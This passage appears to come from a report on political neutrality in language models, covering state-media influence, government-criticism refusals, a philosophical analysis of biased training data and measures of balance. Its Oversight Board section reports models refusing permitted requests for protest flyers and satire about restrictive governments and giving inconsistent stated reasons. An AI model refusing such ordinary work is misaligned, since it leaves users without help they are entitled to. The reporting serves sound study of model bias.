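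When the models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, their agreement with Wikipedia rose in seven of eight combinations, as expected, since they were reading the source they were scored against. Wikipedia is a reasonable standard for who controls a territory, but a government that disputes its account would not accept lower agreement with Wikipedia as evidence of error.

Li and colleagues also compared how often a model agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory and in its rivals' languages. They measured the gap as a relative difference, so rates of 80% and 40% would give a gap of 100%. For Llama 3.1 and Command-R, the gap exceeded 100% when the model read only English articles from the country whose language the question was in. Articles in that country's own language produced a smaller gap. So a model that answered a question in Russian using Russia's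 English-language media would tend to be more partisan than one that used its Russian-language media. Either the English articles are more one-sided or models are more easily persuaded in English, but the experiment could not show which.

When the models received articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages and the gap shrank, for every model and both kinds of article. But agreement with Wikipedia, the measure of accuracy here, was then at its lowest.

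The experiment used older models and gave them only state media, whereas a chatbot that searches the web will usually find other sources too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more realistic test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or did not challenge a question that assumed one. A search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information. The chatbots failed less often, even though the standard for search engines was arguably more lenient. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them, so they seem to have treated some of these sources sceptically.

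Domestic partisan groups can also get their text into chatbot answers. In September 2026, NewsGuard audited 168 chatbot answers about elections and found that 81 (48.2%) cited partisan sites that resemble local news outlets. Readers may trust an answer more than they should when its sources include what looks like a small-town newspaper. But a citation does not show that the site changed what the chatbot said. Truth Search's answers to Brookings' quizzes, for example, came out left of centre despite its conservative sources. Measuring the effect of the local-looking sites would require asking the same questions with those sites blocked.

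### Refusing to criticise governments

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

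The permissive group included Chile, Japan and the United States, and the restrictive group included China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. According to the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board chose the restrictive countries because they enforce laws against criticising the authorities. It sent its requests from an Australian internet address to models that ran mainly on computers in the United States, so neither the user nor the model was subject to those laws.

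Some of the models gave reasons for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against Thailand's king, saying it could not violate the country's laws on insulting the monarchy. Others said they never criticised named leaders, but then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. As the Oversight Board warns, such explanations do not reliably explain why a model behaved as it did.

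The study does not show whether training data or developers' choices caused the difference, because it examined only the models' outputs. The Oversight Board says that biases in the data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or some combination could be responsible. The study also does not confirm Waight and colleagues' findings, because it used English, the language in which their models were less favourable to China, and mostly measured whether a model would write something rather than how favourably the model described a government.

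The models' answers suggest caution more than admiration for restrictive governments. Answers that advised against protesting in those countries often cited danger and legal risk, and answers that advised against supporting the governments cited human rights. If the models had absorbed those governments' self-praise, their answers would probably have been different.

Models probably refuse requests because developers trained them to, since pretraining alone gives a model no particular tendency to decline. They may protect Thailand's king and not Britain's because developers trained them to avoid requests that could get someone hurt, and the models had learned from news reports that people go to prison for insulting the Thai monarchy. This is more plausible than six companies each writing a rule to protect one king and not the other. If so, the data and the developers' choices would have produced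 the difference together, without anyone intending it.

Researchers could test this explanation by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training. If the gap between Thailand and Britain appeared only after general safety training that mentioned neither country, the developers' instructions alone could not explain it. Commercial developers could help by publishing any government requests to change their models' answers, as the Oversight Board recommends.

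## Whether shaped data rule out a neutral model

Suppose that ten newspapers in a corpus credit a tax cut with lowering unemployment, and all ten copied the claim from the same ministry. A model that learns from those newspapers will tend to repeat it. Examples like this make it tempting to conclude that no language model can be neutral:

1. Institutions with interests of their own shape the text from which language models learn.
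2. A model's political answers depend on that text.
3. An answer that depends on interested sources is not neutral.
4. Therefore no language model gives neutral political answers.

Fisher and colleagues reason similarly when they call neutrality technically impossible for AI. They argue that biased datasets and raters make the model biased, often unintentionally. They conclude, more cautiously, that removing bias completely is an unsolved research challenge, which leaves open the possibility of solving it. They also point out that models generate words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a biased answer, but this would be equally true of a model trained on perfect data.

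Unlike the arguments against a neutral BBC, the argument from shaped data is specifically about language models, so it could succeed even if people can be neutral.

### Interests and dependence

Nearly all text in a corpus is institutionally shaped, so the opening premise is true if any institutional interest counts. But the relevant interests are those in what people believe about the question at hand. A weather service that wants a bigger budget still has no reason to misreport rainfall. A finance ministry does want people to credit its tax cut, and the opposition wants them to credit something else.

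"Depend" can also mean two things. In one sense, all of a model's answers depend on its data, including the answer that 7 × 8 is 56, because a model trained on no text could answer nothing. Schools and textbook publishers wrote much of the text behind that answer, but they would have taught the same product whatever their politics. In the second, more worrying sense, an answer depends on the data if it would have been different had some institution wanted it to be. Llama 2's answer about whether China is an autocracy was dependent in this sense, since it changed from yes to no after the model was trained on scripted news. Commercial models probably have some of this dependence, but much more on some questions than on others.

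Developers can train a model away from the most common views in its corpus, so the corpus alone does not determine the model's answers. This does little to refute the argument that shaped data rule out a neutral model, because developers are also institutions with customers and regulators to please. A defender of the argument can count them among the interested parties.

### The genetic fallacy

The argument depends mainly on the premise that interested sources make an answer non-neutral. This premise resembles the genetic fallacy, which the philosopher Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, describes as supposing that a belief's origin generally settles whether it is true. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the fallacy in 1934. At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach, who had lost his post in Berlin and moved to Istanbul, distinguished how someone arrived at a theory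 from whether the theory is justified. According to Srinivasan, Reichenbach apparently wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out that the Nazis' restrictions on smoking are no argument against smoking bans, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. People would have discovered the harm even if the Nazi party had never existed.

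These examples are about truth, so they may not settle whether an answer can be neutral, since a partisan witness may tell the truth without being neutral. But partisan sources don't necessarily make an answer partisan either. Suppose a judge in a boundary dispute between two neighbours knows only what their lawyers have told her, and each lawyer's job is to be one-sided. She can still write a summary that both lawyers accept as fair. That summary is neutral between the neighbours although all its sources are interested, so the premise is false as it stands.

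The judge would have had much more trouble if only one neighbour had sent a lawyer. She might have suspected that the other had a good reply, but she could not have put it in her summary. A better premise would therefore include the conditions under which interested sources prevent a neutral answer.

### When the source would have said it anyway

The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* questions whether reasoning from origins is a fallacy at all, since it is hard to see what could make a belief reliable other than the process that produced it. People trusted the chess computer Deep Blue because they knew how its program searched for moves, although they could not check the search themselves. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a distant war can't inspect millions of training documents, so how the model arrived at its answer matters a great deal to her. It matters less for a question about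 smoking, where she can look at separate evidence.

In philosophy, a debunking argument undermines a belief by explaining where it came from. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives the example of someone who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any such planet. The reader should stop believing the book. Korman breaks these arguments into two premises. The first is that the facts have no suitable part in explaining why people hold the belief. The second is that a belief with no such connection to the facts is unjustified, or has some similar defect.

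A common defence of the second premise is that such beliefs are insensitive, meaning that people would have held them even if the facts had been different. A ministry's script is often insensitive in the same way. If the ministry would have credited the tax cut with lowering unemployment whatever the real cause, the script gives a reader no reason to believe that the tax cut lowered it.

The connection to the facts can be indirect. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, note that crude versions of this idea would wrongly rule out beliefs about the future. The moon's orbit explains both next year's eclipse and its prediction in this year's almanac, even though the eclipse did not cause the prediction. An official forecast can likewise deserve trust if it is based on the conditions that will produce the outcome.

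Even a successful debunking argument does not show that a claim is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. One can infer from a claim's source that the claim is false only if the source is wrong more often than right. Klement thinks such sources are rare, though a government that denied planning to devalue its currency mainly when it was about to do so would be one. Someone who discovers that they have been reading a script should usually go back to what they believed before reading it, rather than believing the opposite.

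Klement also describes how a claim's origins can support it. A user might think that a chatbot's claim is probably true because many people wrote it, and the best explanation for their writing it is that they had checked it. This is reasonable until a better explanation turns up. In Klement's comparison, a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store will probably buy something, but not if he is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. A leaked directive telling newspapers to print the claim would similarly undermine the user's inference, because it would better explain why so many people wrote it.

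### Ten reports

The damage can be calculated. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a claim is true, and that a report of it is three times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × P(report | true) / P(report | false),

where P(report | true) is the probability of the report if the claim is true. One report therefore raises the odds to 3 to 1.

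If ten reporters investigate independently and make their mistakes separately, each report multiplies the odds by 3, and the result is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1. If one reporter investigates and nine newspapers reprint the story without checking it, the nine copies would appear whether the original was right or wrong, so they add no evidence. If a ministry orders all ten newspapers to print the claim regardless of its truth, none of the ten reports is evidence for it.

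| Where the ten reports came from | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent investigations | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |
| One investigation and nine copies | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| A script issued regardless of truth | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Readers seldom know which row applies to them, and even a slight chance that the reports were scripted can make them much weaker evidence. Suppose each of ten independent reporters would publish the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The probability that all ten publish it is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, if it is true, and 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.0000001, if it is false, a ratio of 59,049 to 1. If there is also a 1% chance that a ministry has ordered all ten to print the claim whether or not it is true, those probabilities rise to about 0.016 and 0.010, and the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1.

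The odds fall so far because ten independent reporters would rarely all publish the same claim, even a true one, so their agreement is evidence of a script. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.3 instead, their agreement would be weaker evidence of one, and the odds would be about 35 to 1.

### What counting words leaves out

In all three rows of the table, the corpus contains the claim ten times, and the pretraining objective has no term for the reason it appears. Suppose the corpus also contains two independent reports that the claim is false, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. A model that matched these frequencies would affirm the claim with probability 10/12, or 83%. Someone who knew that the ten reports came from a script issued regardless of truth would ignore them. If this person started from even odds, the two contrary reports would bring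 the odds to 9 to 1 against the claim, which is a probability of 10% that it is true.

Real models can do better than a simple count. Independent reporters tend to use different words and mention different details, and developers delete many verbatim copies before training. Models also learn from books and articles about propaganda, which may help them associate an official style with claims that other writers dispute. But when a blogger paraphrases a script without naming its source, which Waight and colleagues compare to laundering, most of these clues disappear and the paraphrase looks like another independent report.

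Censorship causes a different error, because it removes reports instead of multiplying them. Suppose police in a city may have shot a hundred protesters, and nobody invents reports of shootings. With a free press, there might be a 95% chance that some report of a real shooting would survive. Finding no report would then be 20 times as likely if the shooting never happened as if it did. If censors cut the chance of a surviving report to 2%, finding none would be 98% likely after a shooting and 100% likely without one, so finding no report would shift even odds only to 1.02 to 1 against a shooting.

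A model trained on the censored archive gets no signal that anything is missing. It learns that sentences about the city's police rarely go on to mention a shooting, just as it would if the police had behaved well.

### People have origins too

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by their meaning ("bachelors are unmarried") from statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Philosophers from Harvard mostly rejected it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

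Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's case to ask when such discoveries should change people's minds. They cannot always do so, because upbringing and education influence nearly everything people believe. Vavova's answer depends on whether an error is probable or merely possible. In her example, volunteers watch a video, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy relieves patients' suffering. The experimenters then reveal that half the volunteers saw subliminal images that made them misread the data. Each volunteer now knows there is a 50% chance that they misread it, and should become less confident. The experimenters might have seen such images too, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

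Some institution may have skewed the training text behind any answer a language model gives, just as someone may have misled any reader. That possibility alone is a poor reason to distrust a particular answer. Finding that much of the text about a country's leader comes from government scripts is a much better reason to distrust the model's answers about that leader.

Judges and reporters also learned from schools, newspapers and families that had opinions, yet some of them are fair, at least between two named parties. If learning from institutions with their own interests ruled out neutrality, it would rule it out for judges and reporters too, and the problem would not be specific to language models.

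A defender of the argument could reply that people can check what they read. A reporter can visit a factory to see whether it is hiring, while a model in pretraining has only the text. This difference is real but limited, because most people know about foreign wars only from what others tell them, and retrieval can give a model documents that its corpus lacked. It may matter more that so many people use the same model. Ten judges from different schools will make some different mistakes, so an appeal court can catch a few of them, but one model asked ten times will tend to repeat its mistakes.

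In its broadest version, the argument is that nobody should trust a belief they owe to an institution. But people usually get their suspicion of institutions from universities, books and newspapers, so by the same standard they should not trust that suspicion either. Srinivasan makes this objection to sweeping debunking arguments in general. One popular principle behind such arguments is that knowledge requires a method that could not easily have led to error. She notes that people are more likely to accept this principle if they recently studied philosophy at Oxford. As she says, this doesn't prove the debunker wrong, but it means the debunker can give others little reason to agree.

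Anyone who keeps trusting their own beliefs has to assume they were lucky in how they came to hold them, which Srinivasan calls genealogical luck. People born after Darwin can know that natural selection explains the apparent design of living things. The theologian William Paley, who died four years before Darwin was born, understandably but wrongly credited a designer. A developer who trusts English text about China more than Chinese text has to assume similar luck. The developer may well have been lucky, since writers in many English-speaking countries can criticise China's government without going to prison. But the developer needs a reason like that one, beyond the English answers seeming right to people who grew up reading English newspapers.

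### Correcting a lean

Shaped text need not prevent neutrality if a developer can find and remove the lean it produces, but it is hard to know what counts as a lean. Suppose 80% of a model's answers credit a tax cut with lowering unemployment, and the developer trains the model until only 50% do. This removes a lean if the evidence was evenly divided, but introduces one if the evidence strongly supported that claim.

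According to Vavova, people who have reason to think they are mistaken about something must evaluate that reason on independent grounds, setting aside the belief in question and the arguments for it. A volunteer in the pet therapy study can't reassure herself by rereading the data and finding it convincing again, because she would also find it convincing if the images had affected her. Similarly, a developer who thinks the tax cut worked can't treat answers that look correct as evidence that the model is unbiased.

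Developers do have some independent grounds. They can check how often each source was right about things everyone could later verify, such as harvests or election results. They can compare sources with opposed interests and give extra weight to what a government's newspaper admits against that government's wishes. They can also test whether the model writes equally good essays for and against the tax cut, which requires a standard for judging essays but no opinion about the tax cut itself.

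A developer also needs to know which way an influence worked. The owner of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high can subtract two, but if she doesn't know the size or direction of the error, she can only trust the scale less. Vavova accepts that people sometimes cannot correct for an influence because they can't find out what it did. A developer in that position could train its model to sound less certain, but not to give the right answer.

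These standards also come from institutions, but a standard only has to be independent of the dispute at hand. Two traders who disagree about the weight of a sack of grain can use a third person's scale, even though a company made it and a government certified it. This becomes harder when the dispute is about the institution that certifies the scales.

### No untouched corpus

Some people would prefer developers to leave the data alone because they think the web as it stands is neutral and any adjustment is political. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the same thinking in constitutional law in *The Partial Constitution* (1993), calling it "status quo neutrality". Bennett quotes Sunstein's definition in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a critical review of the book. Roughly, status quo neutrality means taking existing distributions of property, legal rights and preferences as the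 baseline, and seeing respect for that baseline as neutral and departures from it as partisan.

Sunstein objects that the existing distribution is partly a product of law. People own what they own because courts and legislatures make and enforce property rules. Those rules also affect speech. When the law lets the owner of a television station keep others off the air, the government has already affected who gets heard. With property rights in place, Sunstein writes, there is "no such thing as no regulation of speech". He concludes that a government must justify leaving things as they are as well as changing them.

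Rules also shape the web. Copyright law lets publishers refuse crawlers, libel law deters some accusations, and censors delete others. A corpus builder who copies whatever remains accepts the results of these decisions, including those of governments the builder may despise, so this approach isn't automatically neutral.

*Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) disputes the history behind Sunstein's critique. In a 1987 article, Sunstein argued that the US Supreme Court of the early twentieth century struck down redistributive laws because it regarded markets under the common law, or judge-made law, as natural. Bernstein argues that the Court neither regarded the common law as part of nature nor set out to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. If he is right, Sunstein misdescribed those judges, but treating the status quo as neutral would still be a mistake.

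Bennett's criticism is more serious for developers. Sunstein wants reason to replace the status quo as the source of baselines, and Bennett objects that he never specifies what counts as a good enough reason. Bennett also points out that Sunstein himself relies on the status quo. For example, Sunstein argues vigorously for making broadcasters give airtime to outsiders but asks much less of newspapers, and Bennett thinks only existing regulation can explain the difference.

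A developer faces the same problem. Ceron and colleagues found almost three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 2's main pretraining corpus. Sunstein's critique shows that this ratio has no special standing merely because the crawler and filters produced it, but it leaves open whether the developer should aim for equal numbers, match the electorate's leanings or do something else.

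Sunstein's approach can even support leaving the ratio alone, if there is a reason to do so. A developer that promises never to adjust the political mix has fewer opportunities to favour its political allies, and outsiders can check whether it kept the promise. This is a sensible argument for the rule, but the resulting corpus could still lean heavily to one side.

The lack of an untouched corpus is also a problem for the argument from shaped data. If "shaped" means different from what people would have written without institutions, nobody knows what that writing would have been, and there would have been little of it without schools or printers. A critic who says a corpus leans has to specify another comparison, such as the same corpus without one government's scripts or with the text its censors removed. Researchers can at least approximate these comparisons.

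### Two archives

Suppose two hostile countries, Alden and Brome, each permit only one newspaper, the *Herald* in Alden and the *Courier* in Brome. Soldiers from the two countries fight on a border bridge, and thirty of them die. A developer later trains one model on the *Herald*'s archive, another on the *Courier*'s, and a joint model on both.

The Alden model's answer will be that Brome's soldiers fired first, and the Brome model's will be the opposite. Each can present the other country's case only as a hostile newspaper described it. But the Alden model could be neutral on some questions. If Alden's government doesn't care whether a new railway runs along the coast or inland, and the *Herald* printed good letters in favour of each route, the model can present the case for each as well as its supporters did.

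The joint archive contains much more information than either half. Both newspapers give the same date for the battle and the same number of dead. The two governments are unlikely to have coordinated their stories, so this agreement is good evidence. If each report is three times as likely to appear when the number is right as when it is wrong, together they favour it by 9 to 1. The *Courier* also mentions that Brome's troops had crossed the river the day before, which its government would have preferred to hide. The joint model can learn each country's case from people who believe it, so it can write a summary that is fair to both governments, as the judge did for the two neighbours.

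The archive cannot show who fired first, because each newspaper would have blamed the other country either way. The odds stay at 1 to 1, and another thousand editions would not change them. A ferryman's diary would be more useful than all of those editions if he was three times as likely to blame Brome when Brome had fired first as when it had not.

The archive also lacks anything that both governments wanted to hide. Suppose that after the battle they secretly agreed to close the river to ferries, and each jailed the ferrymen who protested. Neither newspaper mentioned the agreement or the ferrymen's complaints. The joint model would be neutral between Alden and Brome but not between the two governments and the ferrymen. Users might not notice, because an answer that fairly presents two opposing governments looks complete.

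The joint model may also learn less from the archive than a careful historian could. If the *Herald* printed nine times as many articles about the battle as the *Courier* did, a model that matched frequencies would answer that Brome fired first about 90% of the time. The developer could bring this down to 50% by repeating the *Courier*'s articles nine times in training. That would match the evidence about who fired first. But the same 50% would be wrong for Brome's river crossing if the *Herald* reported it and the *Courier* first denied it and later admitted it. The developer could not tell from the number of articles on each side that the two questions need different treatment. If the newspapers were in different languages, the model might also repeat each government's version to its own citizens.

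### The version that stands

The original argument fails because interested sources do not always produce a partisan answer, as the judge and the joint model both show. A narrower version survives:

1. On a particular question, the sources in a model's corpus would have said the same thing whatever the truth, or they leave out one side's case.
2. Neither post-training nor retrieval supplies what is missing.
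3. A model cannot report evidence or present a case that it has no means of knowing or working out.
4. Therefore, on that question, the model either favours the position that its sources favour or has to say that it cannot tell.

The narrower argument seems sound, but it applies to one question and one set of rival positions at a time. It applies to the Alden model on who fired first and to the joint model on the ferrymen, but not to the Alden model on the railway. To use it against a commercial chatbot, a critic would have to identify a question on which the sources are scripted or a side is missing, and show that the developer has not made up for it. China's leaders are a plausible case because there is so much scripted text about them, at least for a model that relied mainly on Chinese sources, but a commercial model has also learned from a great deal of foreign reporting.

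The answer "I cannot tell who fired first" treats both countries alike. But a model gives it for the right reason only if the model has learned, or its developer knows, that the sources are unreliable on this question. The joint model could learn this about the *Herald*, because the *Courier* would readily report that Alden permits only one newspaper. The Alden model probably could not, because the *Herald* would have had little reason to mention it.

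## Balance between viewpoints as the target

The model trained on both Alden's and Brome's newspapers could not determine who fired first, but it could present each government's case fairly. Many people want the same from a chatbot on any disputed question, and they call it balance. The word covers at least four different relations between how a model presents one position and how it presents its rivals, and a developer who improves one can make another worse.

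Suppose a survey finds that 60% of a country's adults want to raise the minimum wage, 30% want to keep it as it is and 10% want to abolish it. A user asks a chatbot what the government should do, and the chatbot can use up to 200 words in its answer.

### Equal space

The simplest kind of balance gives each position the same number of words. If one position gets *a* words and the other gets *b*, the imbalance is |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), which is 0 when the counts are equal and 1 when one position gets nothing. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write answers with one short paragraph for each side. People on both sides approved of these answers at nearly equal rates.

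To use this measure, someone first has to count the positions. If there are two, raising the minimum wage and not raising it, supporters of an increase get 100 of the 200 words. If there are three, and opponents hold two of them, supporters get about 67 words and opponents get 133. If the supporters then split between a $15 minimum and a $20 one, they are back to 100, so a movement can gain space by dividing. The measure also ignores the quality of the arguments, so a text that gave 100 words to one side's best arguments and 100 to the other side's worst would count as perfectly balanced.

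### Equal help for mirrored requests

Someone who asks for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage does not want half of it to argue against one. For such requests, a developer can measure neutrality of treatment by comparing what the model writes for people on opposite sides.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents a test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covers one topic from opposing political perspectives, with requests for essays, funny stories, reviews of the evidence and other help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other gets a low score.

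Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

Because a Claude model was grading Anthropic's own products, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two graders can agree and both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

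A score of 95% also doesn't show whether the failures favored one side. If it means that 95% of the 1,350 pairs passed, about 68 failed, and the same side could have gotten the worse answer in most of them. A model can also pass when each of its answers is one-sided. Only 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers acknowledged opposing views, so someone who saw just one of the remaining answers might well think the model was partisan.

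Anyone who uses this measure assumes that mirrored requests deserve equally good answers. Suppose fifty good studies support one claim about the minimum wage and three support the opposite claim. A model that accurately describes the research behind each claim will present much more evidence in one answer than in the other, and a grader looking for evidence of similar strength will mark the model down.

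OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, written in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without a valid reason. Bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

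OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of all responses were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of those. OpenAI developed its grading instructions using reference answers that illustrate its own published idea of objectivity. The scores therefore measure how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's standard, and someone who rejects that standard has less reason to care about them.

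### Matching public opinion

A chatbot could also give each position space in proportion to its support. If 60% of people wanted to raise the minimum wage, 30% to leave it alone and 10% to abolish it, a 200-word answer would give those positions 120, 60 and 20 words. If the chatbot instead gave one opinion per conversation, it would favour a rise in 60% of conversations. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this distributional pluralism.

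*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023), an influential early study, compared nine language models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of US adults overall and of 60 demographic groups. All nine models are now obsolete. For a yes-or-no question, the study's score is 1 minus the difference between the model's share of "yes" answers and the survey respondents' share. If 45% of the public approved of a president and a model approved 99% of the time, the score would be 1 − 0.54 = 0.46.

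According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of less educated, poorer or conservative people. Newer models that companies had refined with human feedback tended towards those of liberal, better-educated and richer people, and approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Santurkar warned developers against treating the survey data as a benchmark to optimise. Stray and colleagues likewise observe that nobody in this line of research argues that the distribution of public opinion is neutral.

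A developer who did aim to match public opinion would have to choose whose opinion to match. The 200 words would divide differently for Texas, the whole United States and the chatbot's users worldwide. The developer would also have to trust that people answered the survey honestly, which is doubtful in a country that jails the government's critics.

### Covering every reasonable view

To measure coverage, a researcher lists the reasonable views on a question and counts how many of them an answer represents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls this list the Overton window, after a common term for the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, define

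coverage = (views in the window that the answer represents) / (all views in the window)

and average it over many questions.

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

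On gun control, participants fell into six groups. An answer that satisfied only supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six views, for a score of 0.33. Weighting the groups by size would raise its score to 0.66.

The eight models, which newer ones have since replaced, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. The best answers from all eight combined covered only 0.69 of the views. On the weighted score, a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models scored. So the models often left even the largest group feeling unrepresented.

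Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with how slanted people had found the same models in an earlier study. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be chance. The pattern is still plausible, because a vague centrist answer can seem neutral to readers while leaving out what most of them think.

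A model could cover more views just by listing more. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that belong on the reference list. An answer with all six listed views on gun control and six that nobody holds would have coverage of 1 but validity of 0.5.

Models are more likely to omit some views than others. *POW* (2025) found that models rarely voice extreme authoritarian positions, or positions that are socially liberal and economically right-wing. Models also cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*.

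Balance as a target depends on what counts as a reasonable answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues borrow a definition that counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A popular belief would therefore count as reasonable even if the evidence refutes it, as would an unpopular belief with some evidence behind it.

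### Two verdicts on the same company

Two tests from 2026 produced nearly opposite results for OpenAI's models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in the Washington Post, asked several models more than two dozen political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, the highest share of any model, and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% and only left-leaning arguments in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

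OpenAI's model looked like the most balanced of six tested on issues from the Swedish election. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave each model 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and speeches, on each of 107 issues. They worded each request in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way, for a total of 148,302 requests. A language model then labelled the texts on a scale from 2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). When the wording was neutral, OpenAI's model produced mostly balanced or descriptive text on 77 of the 107 issues.

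Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics and showed no clear preference for any party. Grok was the exception and took more conservative positions than the others on migration, crime and gender.

Answer length is part of the explanation. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, while the Swedish researchers allowed 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Critics called the 30-word limit unrealistic, and Anthropic told the Post that Claude usually has more space for context. One critic reran the test on GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT's main free version at the time, and got about the same result as the Post. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the Post's instructions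 it fell to 34%.

The limit can explain why an answer gives only one side, but not why that side was nearly always the left. Gemini also fitted both sides into 30 words.

The Post's instructions may also explain an odd result for Arya, Gab's conservative chatbot. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question in Brookings' quizzes, but Schaul found that it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Post sent its own system prompt with each question. If Gab uses a system prompt to make Arya conservative, the Post's instructions may have replaced it.

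The political middle depends on the country. In Schaul's test, the model behind ChatGPT endorsed single-payer healthcare, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment. That is a left-wing position in the United States, but no party in Sweden's parliament wants to abolish tax-funded healthcare. Bruinsma and colleagues note that when researchers used a similar method in the United States, every model came out closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The same opinions could produce both that result and their own.

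Scoring matters too. The Post counted an answer as two-sided if it contained an argument from each side, even if it went on to recommend one of them. Bruinsma and colleagues averaged scores over many texts, so opposite texts can cancel out. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts purely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 purely against. Its average was

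(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46,

which is fairly close to neutral, although only a third of the texts were.

The Swedish requests also seem to have invited agreement. One of the "neutral" requests was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any of the 107 proposals under neutral wording, and Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. The proposals include both "The rich should pay more tax" and "Lower taxes", so a model that argued for every proposal could appear near the political centre without writing any balanced text. Bruinsma and colleagues caution that support for a proposal as worded is not the same as a left or right lean.

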